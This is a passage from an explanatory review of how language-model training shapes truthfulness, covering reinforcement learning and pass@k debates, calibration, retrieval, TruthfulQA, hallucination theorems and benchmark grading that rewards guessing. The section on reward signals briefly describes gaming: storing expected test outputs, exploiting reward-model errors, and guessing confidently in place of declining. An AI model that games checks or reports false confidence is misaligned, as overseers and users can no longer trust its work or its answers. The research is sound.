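Sharpening did nearly as well as GRPO in mathematics and better in programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on, but it needed about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra computation, accounts for about two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Comparing a trained model with a base model sampled at full temperature therefore exaggerates what training adds.

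Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt the explanation. They found that programs of this kind don't reach their target distribution in a realistic amount of time, and that a simple best-of-n method, which keeps the partial answers with the highest probability under the base model, gives most of the gains. When they trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, accuracy was higher than with low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

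They also show that if the reward in the penalised objective is the base model's own log-probability, suitably scaled, the solution is exactly the base distribution raised to a power, which is a form of sharpening. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities in the three-answer example gives A 0.78, B 0.20 and C 0.02, so the answer with the highest reward in that example becomes even rarer. Karan and Du's sharpening makes the base model's most likely answers more likely, which helps only where those tend to be correct. Training with a checker can also make an unlikely but correct answer more likely, and Yue and colleagues count this as sharpening too, as long as the base model finds the answer within a few hundred attempts.

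### Replies to the sharpening view

The pass@256 total can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had been able to solve before.

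Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

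Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both tests. All the attempts on such problems are wrong, so this training can only make wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on four tests, but the gains were at most 0.4 points on three of them. On the fourth, a 2025 competition with 30 problems, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems. These results are stronger evidence that the decline in pass@256 is avoidable than that training greatly expands the range of problems a model can solve.

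Reinforcement learning more clearly expands what a model can solve where the starting model is weak. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the base model had seen. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised it on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed.

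*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large gain from reinforcement learning on a realistic task, writing formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before this training and 96.3% after it. It solved 33 problems only after the training and one only before. The starting model had already trained on demonstrations, but the result still contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can never enable a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve within a few hundred attempts.

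Other results favour sharpening. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made facts easier to recall, but that its advantage narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that the model had already stored most of those facts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening decisive, but that evidence is a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be one problem in a set of 30.

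Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution needs 40 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, the model will succeed about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, it will succeed about once in eight. Training would then have made the problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new step.

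Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for both kinds of result. They found that reinforcement learning mostly keeps a model close to its starting point, so the model gets better at easy problems first. Hard problems do more to extend what the model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In familiar subjects such as mathematics, this forgetting can outweigh the gains, while in unfamiliar subjects the model has little to forget.

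The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' measurements better than their general conclusion. Standard training on familiar mathematics mainly makes a model more reliable, and often reduces the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts. The same kind of training on harder problems or a less familiar task can produce solutions that the starting model would almost never find. Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest companies train far bigger models for much longer.

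### What each signal rewards

Training on human ratings rewards answers that raters approve of. These tend to be accurate when raters can recognise a correct answer, but in a field they don't know, raters may prefer a confident mistake to a correct answer full of qualifications. They may also prefer an answer that agrees with them. The reward model learns these preferences along with the useful ones, and it can give high rewards to odd texts that no rater would like. Korbak and colleagues warn that language models can exploit such errors.

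Raters also disagree with one another, so a model has no single standard of approval to learn. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in the first project and 63% of the time in a third.

A penalty limits how far a model can drift towards the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct those mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, for the same amount of drift, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's scores without improving what those scores were supposed to measure.

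Training on checked answers rewards a model for passing a check, which is harder to fake than human approval but covers only part of what matters. A program can pass a set of tests by storing the expected outputs instead of calculating them. A wrong argument can end in the right number, and rewarding the final answer reinforces the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues found that also rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced this effect, though they used artificial problems in which every step could be checked.

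Even a genuine gain in test scores may not reflect better reasoning. A mathematics checker often looks for the final answer in a particular format, such as a box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the reply, the base model's scores rose on every test. Training on checked answers therefore usually teaches a model, in part, where to put the answer. The looser rule would make a poor reward, because a model could earn it by boxing several guesses.

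### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Training on text encourages this, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that large language models can be well calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and that post-training made it less so.

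Rewarding correct answers can cause this even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model faces many questions that it cannot tell apart, and the answers it labels A, B and C are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A calibrated base model gives them those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, their average rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the solution gives A a probability of 97%. The model is now right 59% of the time instead of 46% because it nearly always picks the best answer, but its probability for A is far above the 60% chance that A is correct. At β = 1, A's probability would rise only to 68%.

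The probability a model assigns to an answer differs from a written statement such as "I am 60% sure", and developers can train the statement separately. One method is to subtract a penalty from the model's reward, equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If an answer is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 when the model states 60% and 0.38 when it states 97%, so the model gets a higher average reward for stating its uncertainty accurately. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct gives no such incentive.

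### Evidence at the time of answering

Training changes what a model tends to write, but it cannot supply a fact that appeared after training ended. Retrieval can supply such facts by using a search program to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. The model then predicts an answer from P(answer | question, documents) instead of P(answer | question). To use invented numbers, a model might give the name of yesterday's election winner a probability of 0.1%, and adding a news report to the prompt could raise that to 95% without changing the model's weights.

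Giving the model documents from a search is closer to speech recognition than reward training is, because the documents are new evidence about the question, as a recording is about the sentence just spoken. But the model processes them with the same next-token predictions as the rest of the prompt, and it has no separate channel model to check how well an answer explains the evidence. If the search returns an outdated page, the most probable answer may be outdated too.

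Tools extend the same idea. A model can write a calculation, have a program run it, and continue with the result in its context. It can also use one result to decide what to look up next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it has to search for the film first to identify the director, then search for the director.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on two-step questions of this kind in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, with up to five searches per attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had, though a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Training on demonstrations for the same 200 practice problems reduced the number solved from 77 to 73. Reinforcement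 learning helped mostly by improving how the model used search results, and much less by improving its searches.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to react to what its tools return. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's individual steps in a programming task before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model's next step was better than the base model's in only 46.8% of ordinary situations, but in 67.3% of those that followed a mistake. Starting from a mistake, the trained model completed the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Its advantage shrank when the researchers allowed only a few steps, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

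## What training on text rewards: likely statements and true ones

Reward training and retrieval both build on a model that has already learned to predict text, and much of what an assistant can say about the world comes from that earlier training. Nobody labels the training sentences as true or false, so whether the model learns to favour true statements depends on what its loss measures and on what people write.

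### The lowest possible loss

Cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to real text, is the sum of two quantities:

loss = entropy of the text + KL(text, model)

The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the divergence from the previous section's penalty, except that the average is taken over real text instead of text the model writes. It is zero only if the model's probabilities match the text's exactly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses this split to interpret its measurements on images, video and mathematics problems. As models grew, the loss fell towards a constant, which estimates the entropy, and the remaining loss estimates the divergence.

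The best possible model therefore reproduces how often each continuation occurs in each context. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing a certain sentence finish it with a myth, and 30% finish it with the truth. These are the losses for four models, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| Probability of the myth | Probability of the truth | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
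| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.23 |

The first loss is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), and the last is −(0.7 × ln 0.01 + 0.3 × ln 0.99). The entropy is 0.61 nats in every row, so the other 2.62 nats of the nearly always truthful model's loss come from its divergence from what people write. If 70% of the texts stated the truth instead, the model with the lowest loss would give the truth the higher probability. The answer a user gets also depends on the rule for picking words. With the 70/30 split, greedy choice gives the myth every time, while plain sampling gives the truth 30% of the time.

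The loss is averaged over real text, so it rises much less when a model gives some probability to statements that nobody writes than when it gives almost none to statements that people do write. Suppose a model is perfect except that it spreads 5% of its probability over statements that never occur. Its loss rises by only 0.05. If it instead gives a total probability of one in a million to statements that make up 5% of real text, its loss rises by about 0.49.

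### How context changes the best prediction

Suppose a fifth of the texts in the myth example are reference works, and 90% of these state the truth, compared with 15% of the other texts. Overall, 30% still state the truth. A model that ignores the source has an average loss of 0.61 at lowest, while one that uses it can reach 0.40. Training therefore favours a model that uses signs of what kind of document it is continuing. After an opening in the style of an encyclopedia, its best prediction is the truth, with a probability of 90%, which is only as high as the share of reference works that are right. After a forum post, its best prediction is the myth, at 85%.

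Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the lowest possible loss on the next token depends only on the data and falls as the context gets longer. On their fitted curves for short generated stories and Wikipedia articles, ten times as much context removes roughly half of the uncertainty that context can remove. They also argue that a model can use a distant token only if the training set is large enough for its correlation with the next token to stand out from chance. More training text should therefore let a model use cues from further back, perhaps including a title or byline at the top of a long page.

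### Shared mistakes and scattered ones

A real model only approximates the frequencies in its training text, and it might favour correct statements for other reasons, for instance because they follow rules it can learn. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small transformers and 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced the errors for all problems of the same type.

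Krestnikov added up the probabilities of every wrong solution the error program could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct solution beats the wrong one in a pair | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
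| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The third column, which shows the usual test for random errors, is misleading. A problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model with no preference would give half its probability to the correct solution and split the other half among the 12 errors. Each error would get about 4%, so the correct solution would be far more probable than any single error. The same splitting affects paraphrases in multiple-choice tests. By the fairer measure, only the largest of these models favoured correct solutions, and only modestly. The smallest models' shares are low partly because they gave some probability to strings they had never been trained on.

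No model of any size favoured the truth over the single false rule. The shares just below 50% mostly reflect length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, changing only how the errors in the training text were selected. When the models could learn the selection pattern, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%. However, models did favour the truth over a different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution (55.6% at 86 million parameters), and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

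A popular myth is more like the single false rule than like random errors, because many people make the same mistake. When mistakes are scattered, the truth can be the most likely answer even if most texts are wrong. For example, if 30% of texts state the truth and the other 70% are spread evenly over 20 different errors, each error has a probability of only 3.5%, so greedy choice gives the truth. Krestnikov's models were small and mostly learned school mathematics, so their results are weak evidence about facts that follow no rule.

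### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the training text. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643), but this error came from not learning the training text well enough. A model that fits the text better should get the product right but repeat imitative falsehoods more often.

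The graders counted an answer as true if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. They also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a "Professor" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
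| The same, with a conspiracy prompt | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The best-known result from TruthfulQA is that larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers. Part of the smallest model's advantage came from answers with no content. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest model predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Empty answers can't explain the whole decline, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test.

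The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the 817 questions after discarding those that this model consistently got right. But a separate family of models, not used for filtering, showed a similar decline with size. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Imitation probably caused a good part of the decline.

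The share of true answers depended on the prompt. The "Professor" prompt described an expert who researched every answer, avoided common myths and replied "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It nearly tripled the share of true answers, but most of the gain came from the model declining to answer. Informative false answers fell from 79% to 42%, while informative true answers rose by only about three percentage points. The conspiracy prompt, which contained sample answers from a conspiracy theorist, cut informative true answers from 18.2% to 10.9%, so the model failed to give some true answers that it gave in other contexts.

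Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, and on the multiple-choice test the largest versions improved with size again. Their developers had also changed the training. Gopher's developers had filtered its text more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that training, Anthropic's model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. WebGPT, which could search the web, did best of the newer models on written answers but still scored well below humans. The decline with size therefore applies to early models trained to imitate web text, not to large models in general.

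### Errors from error-free text

TruthfulQA concerns falsehoods that are already in the training text. Removing them all would not stop a model from producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People write sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should give them a reasonable probability. But if the model makes up such a sentence by combining a name, a meal and a restaurant, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

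Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes training text with no errors and a model that is calibrated in a particular sense. Among all the statements that the model produces with about the same probability, their total probability must match their total frequency in real text. The bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × facts / possible hallucinations − 7/√n

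Each training document here contains at most one fact. Facts that occur only once show how many facts are missing. If we remove a random statement from the training text and treat it as new, the remaining text contains the same fact unless that was its only occurrence. The share of statements that occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. This estimate, called Good–Turing, also applies to the unseen trigrams that caused problems for speech recognisers. If half of all posts about lunch report something found nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the lunch reports it generates.

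The theorem uses the facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many facts never appear there. A model may still get the facts that appear once right, since it may have memorised them. Kalai and Vempala also point out that their result gives no reason for a model to invent the titles of books and articles, because most titles occur many times. The result also doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. Models make both kinds of error, so these must have other causes, such as limited capacity.

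The bound's correction for the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations can be large. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the correction is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is almost uninformative. The bound works for lunches because the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones.

### Turning the writer back into a scorer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result that does cover birthdays. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The proof uses the model in its old role of scoring texts that come from elsewhere.

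Imagine a test in which half the examples are valid statements from the training source and the other half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible ones. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can attempt it by accepting a string if the model's probability for it is above a threshold, 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the model's mistakes on this test to the mistakes it makes when writing:

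error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

The error rate in writing is the chance that a text sampled from the model is an error. V is the number of valid strings and E is the number of erroneous ones, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their total probability in real text.

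In the proof, twice the sorting error equals the share of real text that the scorer rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts, because the test is half valid text and half errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model's total probability for accepted errors is at least the share of errors accepted. The model's total probability for the rejected strings is within δ of their share of real text. Valid strings account for at most V/E of that total, because each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest belongs to errors. Adding the model's probabilities for accepted and rejected errors gives the inequality.

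Training on text keeps δ small. Suppose a model gives the strings above the threshold a total probability of 60%, but they make up only 50% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly and the others up would lower the loss, so training has not finished. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this rescaling. A small δ is a modest requirement, since even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it. A small δ also fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training.

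### The birthday case

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

Suppose people ask a base model for birthdays, and it has learned the answers to 80% of the questions from its training text. For the other 20%, it gives every date the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the scorer rejects the true dates along with the false ones. It rejects 20% of the valid examples and accepts no errors, which makes its error rate 10%. Each question has two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or 0.5%. The two totals above the threshold are both 80%, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 10% − 0.5%, or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

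Suppose the model says "I don't know" about all the people in the 20%. It makes no errors, and this is consistent with the theorem because δ has risen. "I don't know" is now above the threshold, so the model gives the strings above the threshold a total probability of 100%, while they have only 80% in text that always states a date. Training on such text would undo the change because guessing has a lower loss. For each of these people, the loss is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, if the model guesses evenly, and 10.5 nats if it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the last 1% over the dates. A base model would learn to decline only where the writers of its training text did.

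Greedy decoding would produce a single date for each person and still be wrong 364 times out of 365, so sampling does not cause these errors.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound based on the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. If that share is 20%, the error rate should be at least 20%, less 2/E, δ and a term for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term is about 12 percentage points with a million examples, which leaves a bound of only 8%, but it falls to half a point with a billion. They also show that a calibrated model can get close to the bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

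The same method also covers errors that come from a weak model rather than from missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it treats "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" identically. If it has to finish both sentences with either "her mind" or "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time.

### Objections to the assumptions

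Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and has no notion of truth based on meaning. For a model trained on Wikipedia, everything Wikipedia could contain counts as a fact, and everything else is a hallucination. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, given the training text.

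The second assumption is more doubtful in practice. A newspaper dated 3 March may report that a woman turned 40 that day. Even if no text states her birthday directly, a model that combines the two details can do much better than guess. For this reason, the theorems cover only arbitrary facts, and the 2023 paper also covers cases where unseen statements differ somewhat in probability. The bounds are best read as applying to what remains uncertain after a model has used every available clue, and nobody has measured how much that is for the questions people ask.

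Other simplifications make the bounds too low, if anything. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, one way of writing each fact, and questions of the same kinds as in training, and they expect more errors where these conditions fail. They acknowledge that their categories are crude. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error just as a wholly invented one does, and the framework cannot handle a question about phones from someone who meant only landlines.

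The theorems also leave open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava find that this is not enough. In the 2023 framework, hallucination depends on innovation, their term for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The training data contains only facts, so a model that never produces a new statement cannot hallucinate, but one that does will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, because hardly any of the possible new statements are true. One of the 2023 bounds weakened as the training text grew and eventually became uninformative, which left open the possibility that a large enough collection would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken in this way.

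Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to every other question, never hallucinates. Such a program is consistent with Das and Srivastava's result, provided that "I don't know" is among the replies in the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the research, adds that a model need not be large to decline questions. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge which questions it can answer.

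### Grading that pays for guessing

Post-training could teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for declining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair reply containing made-up information.

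OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last four rows of this table are calculated from its figures:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Correct when it answered | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points, 1 off for each wrong answer | −51 | −4 |
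| Points, 3 off for each wrong answer | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores far higher, but a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty into the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is:

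c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, also deduct points for wrong answers. Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. Without it, a model that suits one threshold will do badly at another, but a model told the threshold could do well at all of them. Evaluators could then check whether the model gives fewer, more accurate answers as the threshold rises.

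They want the established tests to change, because one more specialised test for hallucinations would have little influence next to hundreds that reward guessing. AA-Omniscience is a step in this direction, since its net score takes off a point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Models also respond to instructions about guessing, as Epoch AI found when it told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. That instruction is the easiest to follow, because the best policy is to answer every question. With a threshold of 0.75, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right and decline to answer when that chance is below 75%.

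The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is correct, but there is less evidence that public tests are the reason models keep guessing. OpenAI says the tests contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by influencing which models developers choose to build and release. Reinforcement learning on checked answers has a more direct effect, because it usually treats a refusal as a mistake. The comparison of the two OpenAI models doesn't isolate either cause, since they differ in many other ways. It does show that OpenAI was able to cut wrong answers by about two thirds despite accuracy-based tests, although accuracy fell by two points.

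## Whether the training history explains how assistants behave

Many critics explain the errors of AI assistants by the history of language models. They seldom spell the argument out, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers built language models to score how plausible a text is.
2. A system does what its training optimised it to do.
3. Later training on ratings and checked answers leaves this unchanged.
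4. Assistants therefore aim at plausible text, not at truth.

The claim about what engineers built is mostly correct. Training on text still minimises cross-entropy, as it did for n-gram models. But current models share only this objective with the old speech recognisers. A large neural network is far more flexible than a table of trigrams, and the objective doesn't specify how the network should make its predictions.

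### The loss, the network and the assistant

Suppose a network learns addition from worked sums. The loss measures only how much probability the network gives to the correct digits. The network could lower the loss by memorising the sums or by adding column by column and carrying, and both methods could reach the same loss on the training examples. Only the second method works on sums that weren't in the training examples. A finished assistant might use neither, because it can pass the sum to a calculator. What the loss rewards, what the network computes and what the assistant does are therefore separate questions, and the argument from history infers one from another without evidence.

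*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that training on likelihood captures correlations but doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying rules. In Boolean logic, for instance, accuracy drops sharply as expressions become more deeply nested, even when a model has mastered the basic operations. This warning is fair, but a model may still learn the rules without a guarantee. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from nothing but lists of moves. They could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match.

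*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a weaker and more defensible version of the premise that a system does what its training optimised it to do. It argues that the problem a system developed to solve is a good source of predictions about its strengths and weaknesses. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Similarly, biologists have blamed people's back pain on walking upright with a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

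The back pain example supports only the weaker version. Four-legged ancestry helps explain why people get back pain, but it doesn't imply that they walk on all fours. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues don't expect a model's training objective to explain all its properties. They predict that some tasks will be harder for language models than others of equal complexity, not that the models will be unable to do them. They call the remaining effects of next-word prediction "embers of autoregression". Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it.

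### Parrots, bullshit and role play

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, sets out the best-known sceptical position. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how probably they combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that somebody meant. The paper gives a good reason not to treat fluency as a sign of understanding. Its account of what goes on inside a model is a stronger claim, which fluency alone can neither confirm nor refute.

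In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar tries to hide the truth while a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. They argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit at least in the mild sense that the system produces it without concern for truth. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. On their account, the model produces true and false sentences in the same way.

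Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. The chatbot need not have chosen one, and if the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. On this view, the underlying model still predicts text, but if the character is a careful expert, the model should produce true statements, as far as it has the information. This account fits well with TruthfulQA's results, in which a "Professor" prompt made a model more truthful and a conspiracy prompt made the same model less truthful.

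Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a reason to expect such characters. People write documents to achieve goals, and a document reflects what its writer wanted and believed. A model that infers these goals and beliefs from the opening can better predict the rest. Andreas argues that language models do infer and represent them, though he describes the models of the time as error-prone. His argument concerns what the network computes, and it is compatible with a loss that measures only the probability of text.

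These positions are partly compatible, because a model could represent meanings well and still be indifferent to truth. If Andreas is right, a model that correctly identifies a misinformed writer should reproduce that writer's mistakes. Evidence that a model uses meaning therefore counts against the parrot description but does little to answer the charge of indifference to truth. Researchers can test that charge only with cases where the true answer differs from the expected one.

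### Whether later training leaves the aim unchanged

In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that alignment techniques such as training on human feedback mainly control a model's output and don't significantly alter its internal representation of language. As evidence, he cites earlier GPT models, which handled word and sentence meaning in much the same way before developers used these techniques. He also notes that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree, arguing that training on human preferences can help connect a model's internal states to the world.

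Even if Schüle is right, his claim is about how a model represents the meanings of words, not which answers it gives. Training could make "Canberra" a far more likely answer when the model is asked for Australia's capital, without changing how it represents "Sydney", "Canberra" or "capital". The argument from history also requires that training change the model's answers only slightly, and Schüle doesn't claim that.

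McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes models more than instruction tuning does, because it takes up much more of the training. But the length of a training phase is weak evidence of its influence, since a short period of training on demonstrations is enough to make a base model answer questions directly. In later work on a reasoning model, they say that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimisation that developers applied to the system.

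Training on checked answers optimises for correctness rather than plausibility. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the simplest algorithm of this kind optimises the average probability of a correct answer across questions. GRPO approximately optimises the average of arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of a correct answer to each question. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising p from 1% to 2% on one question counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Neither objective rewards a wrong answer for sounding plausible.

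Researchers dispute whether this training creates new abilities or only sharpens old ones, but the premise is wrong in either case. Even if the training only made solutions that the base model could already find more probable, it would still select them for being correct. Its effect is limited by the range of questions that a program can check. A program can check the value of an integral, but usually not an account of a minor politician's career. For questions of the second kind, an assistant depends on its other training and on whatever documents it can look up.

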